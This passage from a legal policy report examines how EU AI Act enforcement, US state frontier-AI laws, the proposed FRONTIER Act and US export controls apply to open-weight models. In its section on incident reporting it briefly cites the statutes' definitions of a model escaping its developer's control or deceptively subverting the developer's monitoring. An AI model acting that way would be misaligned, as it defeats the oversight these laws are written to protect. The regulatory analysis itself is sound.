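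A developer can avoid the provider's duties by clearly excluding the EU from the model's distribution and use. If a company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU anyway, that company becomes the provider. The Chinese company Tencent has excluded the EU in the licences of several of its Hunyuan models. Such a clause moves the duties to a European business that may know little about how Tencent trained the model, but it doesn't stop anyone from downloading the file.

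It is harder to say how the Commission would enforce the rules against a Chinese developer with no office, customers or assets in the EU. It could impose a fine based on worldwide turnover, but might be unable to collect it. A developer that sells API access or cloud services in Europe has more to lose.

### What the Commission can do and has done

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce all these duties. It usually starts by requesting information under Article 91. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, as Mondaq explains. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that these evaluations can happen before release. That would be the best time to examine an open model, but the guidelines describe cooperation during training as informal, and the Act does not require anyone to delay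 publication until an evaluation is finished.

According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can then request that a developer take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, reduce systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request risk mitigation only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. The article does not set this condition for a recall, which only has to be necessary and appropriate. Before any request, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer, and the Commission can make commitments offered there binding. A developer that ignores a request can be fined.

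The Act defines recall for AI systems but not for models. Recall of a system means any measure aimed at returning it to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. If the Commission applies the same definition to models, the developer of an open-weight model could comply by making a serious effort to have public copies taken down, even if many private copies remain.

The developer's power over companies that host its model depends partly on the licence. Mistral may be able to withdraw permission from companies that host Large 4 under a commercial licence. It cannot do this with Large 3, because Apache 2.0 grants its rights irrevocably. Article 93 is addressed to providers, so it usually doesn't cover a company that hosts an unmodified copy. National authorities can act against a chatbot or other system built on the model, but only under the separate rules for AI systems.

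So far, the Commission's public enforcement consists of requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026. His date is more plausible than Mondaq's 29 August because he represents model providers and saw the process himself, and Euractiv was already reporting on the requests on 26 August. He adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

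The number of recipients is also uncertain. Euractiv and Mondaq report that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright alone. But TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, later said about 10 companies with the most advanced models had received questions on safety and about 20 had received questions on copyright. So 30 may be the approximate total for both topics.

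Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that Virkkunen confirmed OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients. She did not name the Chinese companies. Chinese laboratories lead in open-weight models, so at least one recipient is probably an open-weight developer, but it may have received only the copyright questions.

The safety questions also suit closed developers better. Euractiv reports that the Commission asked how companies prevent humans or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give external evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. An open developer could easily answer the question about evaluators. But if a model's weights were already public, the developer would have to reply that theft no longer matters and that it can monitor use only on its own service.

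In November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their safety incidents, according to Uuk. The open letter he summarises urges the Commission to go further, with evaluations and, if necessary, market removal and fines. As of early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any of these measures against an open-weight developer. The JRC's tests of Chinese models are not an enforcement procedure, and a Commission official told Politico that safety and security are not the tests' main focus.

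## US state frontier laws: equal wording, with thresholds that decide who is covered

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most capable AI models, and none of the three exempts open-weight models. As written, the laws give a developer that publishes its weights the same duties as one that keeps them private. But they apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The leading open models of 2026 were very probably trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, which would leave them outside the laws.

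California's law, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

### Who the laws cover

The three laws share their main definitions almost word for word. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. It is a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

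The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same two thresholds to define who is covered. Neither the definitions nor the resulting duties depend on the model's licence or on whether its weights are public.

The definition of "deploy" seems written with open models in mind. To deploy a frontier model is to make it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Publishing the weights allows all four, including copying, which a closed model's customers cannot do.

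| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Exemption for open weights | None | None | None |
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
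| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

By the usual formula for training compute, Moonshot would have had to train Kimi K3 on about 160 trillion tokens to reach the states' threshold of 10^26 FLOP. That is more than four times the largest training set among the European Commission's examples. The other leading open models have fewer active parameters, so they would have needed even more tokens. Even Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which is well above the EU's threshold, is at less than half of the states' threshold.

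California would have to pass another law to lower its threshold. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in SB 53. It must consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered, and take input from several groups, including "the open-source community", which is the law's only mention of open source. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

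The definitions also affect companies that fine-tune someone else's open model. In California and New York, a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to cross the threshold, so a company that downloads a frontier model and trains it a little further would not become one. Illinois left those words out, and its measure of a model's compute includes the original training run. The Illinois Attorney General could therefore argue that a company fine-tuning an open frontier model is a frontier developer. A court would probably resist that reading, because it would also cover a hobbyist who removes a model's refusals.

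### Frameworks and transparency reports

A large frontier developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and follow it. Among other things, the framework describes how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, and reviews the results before deploying the model. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

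For an open developer, deciding to deploy a model includes deciding to publish its weights, so the framework has to cover that decision, but the developer sets its own standard. Gluck points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither law explicitly requires any specific test. An open developer could therefore comply with either law under a framework that doesn't call for testing what the model can do once someone has trained its refusals away. But if the developer promises such a test in its framework, skipping it is a violation.

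The developer can also change its framework without any authority's approval, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer whose framework rules out publishing a certain model could therefore revise the framework and then publish the model. The developer's duty to describe how it secures model weights covers only unreleased weights, so the duty ends for each model once its weights are public.

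Every three months by default, large frontier developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This is one of the few duties that can alert a state to a dangerous open model while the developer still has the only copy. But none of the three laws lets the state delay the release based on these summaries.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model. The basic report is short and covers matters such as the release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. For an open model, those restrictions would be the terms of its licence. Large frontier developers must also summarise their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. Developers can put all of this in a model card, the description that usually accompanies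 published weights, so the extra work for an open developer may be small.

The laws have a gap for models that developers release in stages, as Mistral did with Large 4. If Large 4 had been a frontier model, Mistral would have had to publish a transparency report when the API preview began. The laws require another report only for a new model or a "substantially modified version", and publishing the weights does not modify the model. Mistral could therefore have argued that it did not need to publish a second report when it released the weights.

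Illinois may have created a second gap. In all three states, giving a third party a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment, which lets developers share a model with testers before release. Illinois added "researching" to those purposes. A developer that published a frontier model under a research-only licence could claim that it had not deployed the model in Illinois. The claim would be weak if anyone could download the weights and use them for something else.

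### Incidents in copies the developer does not control

Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents involving their models. California gives them 15 days from discovery. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

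The laws list four kinds of incident, and they fit open models unevenly:

- **Harm from a catastrophic risk.** This covers private copies. If a criminal group used a downloaded frontier model to carry out a biological attack, the developer's publication of the weights would be the deployment that contributed to the harm.
- **Loss of control that causes death or injury.** The laws do not specify who must have lost control, so an accident with a private copy could count.
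- **Unauthorised access to the weights, or their modification or theft, if it causes death or injury.** This hardly applies to public weights. Anyone may download them, and a permissive licence also authorises people to modify them. A developer whose licence forbids removing safeguards would have a harder time arguing that the modification was authorised.
- **Deception of the developer.** The model must use deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's own controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A private copy that deceives the company running it would not meet this definition.

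For private copies, the duty to report an incident depends on whether the developer learns of it. The deadline starts only then, and the laws don't expressly require developers to look for incidents. Members of the public, such as a host or a victim, can also report incidents directly to the state. But California's Office of Emergency Services is required to review only developers' reports, and may choose whether to review the rest.

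It is also unclear how much a copy can be modified and still count as one of the developer's own models for this purpose. Someone might fine-tune an open model heavily, combine it with other software and cause harm with the result. The laws exclude harm from a model combined with other software only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. New York's law also lets a large frontier developer argue that another person was responsible. That defence would be especially useful to the developer of an open model if an attacker had first removed the model's safeguards.

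### The Illinois audit

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if that is later, a large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the findings. The auditor, who gets access to unredacted documents, reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with its framework and transparency duties. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

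The audit examines the developer's compliance and internal controls, and the auditor does not have to test the model. Publishing the weights therefore does little to simplify or replace the audit. An auditor could find that an open-weight developer had followed its framework even if the framework allowed it to publish a dangerous model.

The law also requires the developer to keep the full report while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward. The five years start when the developer of a closed model shuts down access. For an open model, they might start when the developer deletes its own upload, or never start if copies that others still share count as deployed.

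### Four developers

Meta is a large US company that publishes weights, and its revenue is far above $500 million. If it published a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, every duty in the three laws would apply to it. A state could enforce those duties because Meta has offices and assets in the United States.

A company such as OpenAI, which keeps its largest model closed and publishes the weights of smaller ones, may be a large frontier developer because of its closed model. But the framework and the transparency reports concern only frontier models, so an open model below 10^26 FLOP is not covered, even if the company trained it to imitate the larger one.

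A US start-up that used investors' money to train a frontier model, but had less than $500 million in annual revenue, would be a frontier developer but not a large one. It would have to publish the basic transparency report, report incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It would not need a framework or an audit.

The states have little power to enforce even these duties, because the civil penalties in all three laws apply only to large frontier developers. California's Attorney General could not use SB 53 to fine the start-up for publishing weights without a report. But California and Illinois forbid any frontier developer to retaliate against employees who work on safety incidents and report a serious danger, and in California those employees can sue over retaliation.

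The revenue threshold tends to favour open developers, because a company that gives its model away earns less from it than one that charges for access. But revenue from affiliates also counts, whatever its source, so a start-up that belongs to a large group would be a large frontier developer even if its model earned nothing.

SB 53 does not limit its scope to developers in California or the United States, so being based in China does not exempt a laboratory. Gluck contrasts this with the RAISE Act, which applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". That limit does little to exempt open-weight developers. Although a closed developer can block customers in New York, an open-weight model operates there as soon as somebody in the state runs a downloaded copy.

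The wording of the laws could cover a Chinese laboratory whose models Americans download. Xiaomi, whose revenue is far above $500 million, would be a large frontier developer if it trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Its MiMo-V2.6-Pro would have needed about 400 trillion training tokens to exceed that threshold, so the compute requirement very probably excludes the company.

Enforcement would be difficult even against the developer of a model above the threshold. The Attorney General would have to prove how much compute the developer used, which the published weights alone do not show. A US court can bind a foreign company only if the company has sufficient contacts with the state. Selling API access to Californians would probably be enough, but uploading a file to a worldwide repository might not be. Even if the state won, it might be no more able than the European Commission to collect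 the penalty, because courts rarely enforce another country's civil penalties.

The states also cannot enforce these laws against a domestic party in place of a foreign developer. The three laws place no duties on a repository or host as such and, unlike the AI Act, do not require a foreign developer to appoint a local representative. New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with their owners and contact details, and can charge $1,000 for each day it is missing. A developer that ignored the larger penalties would probably ignore this one too.

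The California and Illinois laws don't exempt universities. New York's RAISE Act exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models, as well as Empire AI, the state's public research computing consortium. If Columbia and Stanford each published a frontier model from academic research, the act would exempt Columbia but not Stanford, even though users in New York would be running Stanford's model on their own machines.

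Stanford might be a large frontier developer, since many big universities take in more than $500 million a year and the laws do not limit revenue to income from AI. A public university could have a defence in New York and Illinois, whose laws define a person in terms of non-governmental organisations. These cases are hypothetical for now, because few universities could afford a training run large enough for the laws to apply.

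### How the shutdown duty disappeared

California's first attempt at a frontier law would have affected open developers much more. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to make sure it could fully shut the model down. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm from the model and its derivatives, which included copies that others had fine-tuned with relatively little compute.

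Developers of open-weight models objected that they could not shut down copies on other people's machines. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, responded by amending it to limit the shutdown duty to models and derivatives under the developer's control. This addressed that objection, but critics still feared the bill would harm open research. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that its developer might have to switch off. The duty of care also remained, so a developer could still have been liable if someone removed the safeguards from its published model and caused harm.

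Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His main published reason was that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, kept the compute threshold that Newsom had criticised but dropped the shutdown duty and the duty of care. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The objection from open developers therefore had a more lasting influence on the law than Newsom's objection.

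New York's law changed in a similar way. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026), the original RAISE Act applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute to train. It also covered models distilled from these if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. It prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This prohibition could have delayed or prevented an open release, since it applied before the weights were public.

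Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after the legislature agreed to change it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she had objected that the bill imposed broad obligations without enough detail, and the amendments aligned it with California's law. They removed the distillation clause and the prohibition on deployment before either took effect. Removing the distillation clause matters for open models because a distilled model can be very capable and still fall below the compute threshold.

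### The federal FRONTIER Act and the state laws

Congress may replace these state laws. On 4 June 2026, days after an executive order set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, meaning that federal law would have displaced them.

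The Senate had already rejected a broader form of preemption in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to win in court.

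The June draft divided even supporters of federal regulation. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but concluded that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which turned the draft's frontier-model rules into a separate bill. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), it would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers about catastrophic risk from frontier AI. That is a narrower subject than AI development in general. The word "new" suggests the three existing laws might survive, but this would be hard to reconcile with the sponsors' aim. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen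 Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents the bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows most of its definitions from SB 53, and neither those definitions nor its transparency duties exempt open weights. But the bill explicitly addresses staged releases. It lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification, if the change makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. In that case, a developer that first offered the model through an API would have to publish a second transparency report, including the results of that assessment, by the time it published the weights.

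The bill also replaces the states' single revenue line with two tiers, both measured over the previous three years:

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, annual compliance audit, registration |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

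The lower revenue threshold would cover some open developers that spend heavily but earn little. An open laboratory with almost no revenue would still be exempt from the framework and audit requirements, however much it spent. But it would become liable for violating the basic duties, because the bill's penalties apply to every frontier developer. They run up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately.

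For very large developers, the assessment goes further than the Illinois audit. The verification organisation must judge whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. An open-weight developer could cite the benefits of giving researchers and companies the weights, but the organisation would also have to consider what people could do with modified copies.

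The bill would also give the Secretary of Commerce emergency power to restrict a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. Such an order could stop an open developer from publishing, but like an EU recall, it would not reach copies already downloaded.

The FRONTIER Act shares the state laws' main limitation for open models. Its threshold starts at the same 10^26 FLOP, and the Commerce Department could raise it but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less compute, Congress would have to act to cover those models.

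LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill on 9 September as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with no action since its referral on the day it was introduced. The November 2026 elections did not end the bill, because the current Congress sits until 3 January 2027. If Congress has not passed it by then, it lapses and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

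## US export controls: the published exclusion and the 2025 diffusion rule

Under US export controls, a developer that publishes its weights usually needs no licence to send them abroad, however capable the model is. This is because the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) exclude published technology and software, under a general principle that predates concern about AI models. In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the EAR, created a licence requirement for the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not for open-weight models. Four months later, the Bureau announced that it would rescind the requirement and would not enforce it in the meantime.

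### How the regulations decide what needs a licence

An exporter must first determine whether an item is subject to the EAR. The EAR cover most goods, software and technology in the United States, as well as US-origin items abroad and some foreign products made with US technology. If an item is not subject to the EAR, the exporter has no further EAR requirements to check.

If the item is subject to the EAR, the exporter classifies it. The Commerce Control List gives each type of item on it an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 748* designates items not on the list as EAR99. AI model weights received the number 4E091, in which the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology.

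Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item's classification and destination, although exports to some buyers or for some uses need one even if the item is classified as EAR99. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 740*, a licence exception allows an export that would otherwise need a licence if the exporter meets certain conditions. If no exception fits, the exporter must apply for a licence, and the Bureau reviews the application under a stated policy, such as a presumption of approval or denial.

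A closed developer exports its weights when it copies them from a data centre in Virginia to one in Dublin. Copying them from Dublin to Mumbai is a reexport, which the EAR also cover. But a customer in Dublin who sends a question to a model in Virginia receives only the answer, and the weights stay in Virginia.

### What counts as published

Section 734.7 of the EAR contains the published exclusion. Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online copy of federal regulations, unclassified technology or software is published once someone has made it "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The section's examples include public libraries, open conferences and posting on a website that the public can visit. Uploading weights to Hugging Face fits the last example.

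Published technology and software are not subject to the EAR, so exporters don't need a licence exception to share them. An exporter who relies on an exception must meet its conditions and may have to report the shipment, whereas someone who forwards a published model to a company in China has no conditions to meet under the EAR. Sanctions and other laws may still restrict dealings with that company.

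The section 734.7 test is also easier to meet than the EU's test for a free and open-source licence. The EU exemption requires the model to be available for free, whereas section 734.7 allows subscriptions that anyone can buy. The EU also looks at restrictions on use, while the wording of section 734.7 concerns only restrictions on passing the material on. A US developer could forbid all commercial use of its model, lose the EU exemption and still have published the model under US export law.

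### Doubts about the exclusion

Many open-weight licences restrict dissemination to some extent. For example, Mistral's research licence for Ministral 8B lets people share the model only for non-commercial research. If a US developer used the same terms, the Commerce Department could argue that the model was not published, because people could not pass it on freely. The developer could answer that anyone in the world can download the file from a public website, which is one of the section's examples of publication. The developer would probably have the better argument, since export controls are meant to keep certain recipients from getting technology and the licence would not do that. But the text supports both readings, and a clause that bars redistribution altogether would be harder to defend.

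It is also unclear when the exclusion begins. The weights are private and subject to the EAR until they are uploaded, and the upload may itself send them to a server or reader abroad. On a very strict reading, the first copy would leave the country before the model was published. A court would be unlikely to adopt this reading, because it would make the example of posting on the internet almost useless.

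Sharing the weights before release is riskier. A US developer might send its weights to a foreign cloud company a week early so that the company can offer the model on release day. Section 734.7 covers some advance sharing of material that its author intends to publish, including with foreign co-authors, journal reviewers and researchers doing fundamental research. It does not mention commercial hosts. If the weights needed a licence that week, the developer would probably still need one despite planning to publish them.

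Section 734.7 also does not specify who has to publish the material. If a thief posted a closed model's weights on a public website, one could argue that the weights were no longer subject to the EAR because they were available to everyone. The government would presumably resist this argument, since it would allow a theft to remove an export control.

The Commerce Department can also narrow the exclusion, and it has done so for other technologies. Some published encryption software remains subject to the EAR unless its source code meets further criteria. Computer files for making a firearm also remain subject to the EAR if someone posts them online in a form that a 3D printer or similar machine can use directly. A published model is similar in that anyone with enough hardware can run the file as it is. The Department could therefore try to narrow the exclusion for model weights too, although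 developers would very likely challenge this as a restriction on speech.

### The control on closed weights

The diffusion rule, which the Commerce Department published in the last week of the Biden administration, was mainly about advanced chips. It also added a control on model weights, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) presents as a complement to the chip controls. The chip controls were meant to stop other countries from training the most advanced models themselves, and the weights control was meant to stop them from obtaining finished US models. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters did not have to comply until 15 May (Faegre Drinker, *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*, 2025).

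ECCN 4E091 covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold that the state frontier laws also use. Exporting them required a licence for every destination, including close allies. The ECCN excluded open-weight models regardless of training compute.

The control also did not cover some closed models. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of most of the rule's text, the control did not apply to a model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to train one as capable as the most advanced published model. The rule defined capability as the combined result on widely used benchmarks.

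If C is the closed model's training compute and P is the compute needed to match the best published model, a closed model came under the control only if

C > 10^26 and C ≥ P

The threshold was therefore 10^26 FLOP or P, whichever was higher, and it could rise without government action. Suppose the leading published model used 3 × 10^26 FLOP and another developer would need the same amount to match it. 4E091 would then not control a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, even though that is twice the fixed threshold. The table shows the result for three closed models.

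| Closed model's training compute | P is below 10^26 | P is 3 × 10^26 | P is 6 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Licence | No licence | No licence |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Licence | Licence | No licence |

The example assumes that a developer would need the same amount of compute as the published model's developer used, but the two amounts can differ a lot. DeepSeek, for example, reported mostly better results for V3 than for Llama 3.1 405B, with less than a tenth of the compute. A very efficient open model hardly raises the threshold if P means the compute that the most efficient developer would need, but it might raise the threshold by a factor of ten if P means what a typical developer would need.

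Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* gives a simpler version of the test, in which closed models less powerful than the most advanced open-weight models are free of controls even above 10^26 FLOP. This is probably what the Bureau intended, but the rule's text compares compute rather than capability. For example, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP might be weaker than a published model trained with 5 × 10^25. The closed model would need no licence under the law firm's summary, but it would need one under the rule's text if other developers could also match the published model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

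As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability, so P falls unless someone publishes a better model. A closed model that could be exported without a licence one year could therefore need one the next, even though neither it nor the best published model had changed. A developer who was unsure could ask the Bureau to confirm that a model was outside the control.

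### How one publication frees closed rivals

Under this test, a developer that published a leading model removed the licence requirement for rivals with closed models as well as for itself. Suppose two US laboratories each have a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. To store the weights abroad, each needs either a licence or a licence exception that requires strict security. A third company then publishes a model that would take 3 × 10^26 FLOP to match. The two laboratories no longer need a licence or an exception under 4E091, even though they have published nothing and made no security commitments.

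The test refers to the most advanced published model from any country, so a Chinese laboratory's release could have freed US companies to export closed models trained with similar compute. This makes sense because withholding a weaker model from people who can already download a stronger one achieves little and costs the US developer business.

But it also means that the developer most willing to publish its weights would have set the control threshold for everyone else. The security exemption in the EU's Code of Practice has a similar effect because it also depends on the best downloadable model.

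The published weights would have been outside the EAR altogether, but the closed rivals' weights would have remained subject to it, probably as EAR99. The rivals would therefore still have needed licences to export them to embargoed countries and to certain military users and blacklisted companies.

Under the diffusion rule, the open models of 2026 would probably have exempted few, if any, closed models from control. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on 36 trillion tokens, the training used about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Unless other developers needed at least five times as much compute to match it, P would have stayed below 10^26 FLOP and the fixed threshold would have applied.

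### Modified copies of published models

If someone fine-tunes an open-weight model and keeps the result private, the original remains published, but the modified weights are a new file that the public cannot get. Section 734.7 doesn't clearly cover that file, because it applies to what someone has made available to the public. If the modifier publishes the new version too, the section clearly applies to it.

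The doubt would have made little difference under 4E091 for models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A company would have had to add another 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, about 1.6 times the original training run, to reach 10^26. Ordinary fine-tuning uses only a tiny fraction of that amount.

The harder case is a small private change to a published model that was itself trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Suppose the original took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and is the best published model, and a company adds 10^24 to adapt it to medical work. If the original training counts, the adapted model has used slightly more compute than the best published model, so the moving threshold doesn't exempt it. Requiring a licence for it would make little sense, because a foreign buyer could download the original and repeat the fine-tuning with relatively little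 compute. Counting only the added compute would avoid this problem, but it would also let a developer build a much stronger closed model on a published one and report only the compute it added.

The rule was clearer about modified versions of closed models. In AGORA's copy, 4E091 includes, for models produced abroad, versions altered by fine-tuning or by quantization, which compresses weights by storing each number less precisely. A controlled model compressed in a foreign data centre would therefore still have been controlled.

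The rule also limited fine-tuning by data-centre operators that the Bureau had approved to receive large numbers of chips. Outside the United States and 18 allied countries and territories, these operators could not train a model covered by 4E091 without permission. They could fine-tune one if this used no more than 25% of the original training compute. The limit resembles the EU's one-third threshold for deciding when a modifier becomes a provider, but its purpose was to keep the training of advanced models in trusted countries.

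### Models trained abroad on US chips

Foreign-direct-product rules extend the EAR to items made abroad with certain US technology or equipment. The diffusion rule added one for model weights. A foreign model was subject to the EAR if it met the definition in 4E091 and its developer had produced it in a facility whose main equipment was advanced computing hardware also subject to the EAR. In practice, this meant data centres full of Nvidia or similar chips.

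The diffusion rule could have applied to models trained outside the US, such as Mistral's Large 4, which was trained in Europe on Nvidia GPUs. If the rule had been in force and Large 4 had taken more than 10^26 FLOP to train, its weights would have been subject to US export law during the three-week preview, while they were still private. Mistral would have needed a US licence, or an exception, to copy them from France to another country. The published exclusion would have applied once Mistral put the weights on Hugging Face.

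A Chinese laboratory that trained a closed model of that size on US-controlled chips would also have come under the rule, although the Bureau would have had trouble enforcing it. Publishing the weights would have ended the laboratory's obligations for them. The rule therefore gave foreign developers a legal reason to release their weights.

### The exception for allied companies and the presumption of denial

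Companies from the United States and the 18 allied countries and territories could use a licence exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). The allies include Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, but only ten of the 27 EU members. The eCFR's *§ 740.27 License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* requires the company receiving the weights, or its ultimate parent, to have its headquarters in one of these places. The recipient can then store the weights almost anywhere, but not in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China.

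Operators had until January 2026 to make the storage facility meet strict security standards. The weights had to be on devices that no other organisation used. Operators had to limit how fast data could leave through each connection, to stop anyone from secretly copying the weights. The server area could not have windows, and the site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. These standards did not apply to a developer that published an equally capable model.

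For companies from anywhere else, including Poland and India as well as China, the Bureau would presume that it should deny the licence. A bank in Warsaw would very likely have been unable to run a leading closed model on its own servers. It could still have used the same model through an API, on which the rule placed no new restrictions, or downloaded an open one.

### Why the government excluded open weights

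The Bureau of Industry and Security said briefly that not requiring a licence for open-weight models was consistent with its general practice. It cited a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another Commerce Department agency, which had recommended monitoring the risks of open-weight models rather than restricting them at that point. The Bureau also wanted the controls to cover only the most serious risks at the frontier and to leave the vast majority of AI technology alone. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls on Export, Reexport and Transfer* (2025) reads the exclusion as the government's present assessment of the risks and benefits, which suggests that the government could have changed it if open models became more dangerous.

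One objection to excluding published weights is that the Bureau's reasons for the global licence requirement apply to them too. The Bureau justified the requirement partly on the grounds that stolen weights "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously", which is just as true of weights that a developer publishes on purpose. Under the rule, a US company would have needed a licence to give one Indian university a closed model under tight security, but it could have given an equally capable model to everyone, including the Chinese military, by posting the weights online. The Bureau also wanted time to understand the risks of each generation of models before the most advanced weights spread around the world, and publishing the weights of even one such model would have ended that delay.

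In January 2025, however, the exclusion probably had little practical effect. Even a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B was below the fixed threshold, so 4E091 would not have covered it even without the exclusion for open weights. The objection was about models that developers might publish later.

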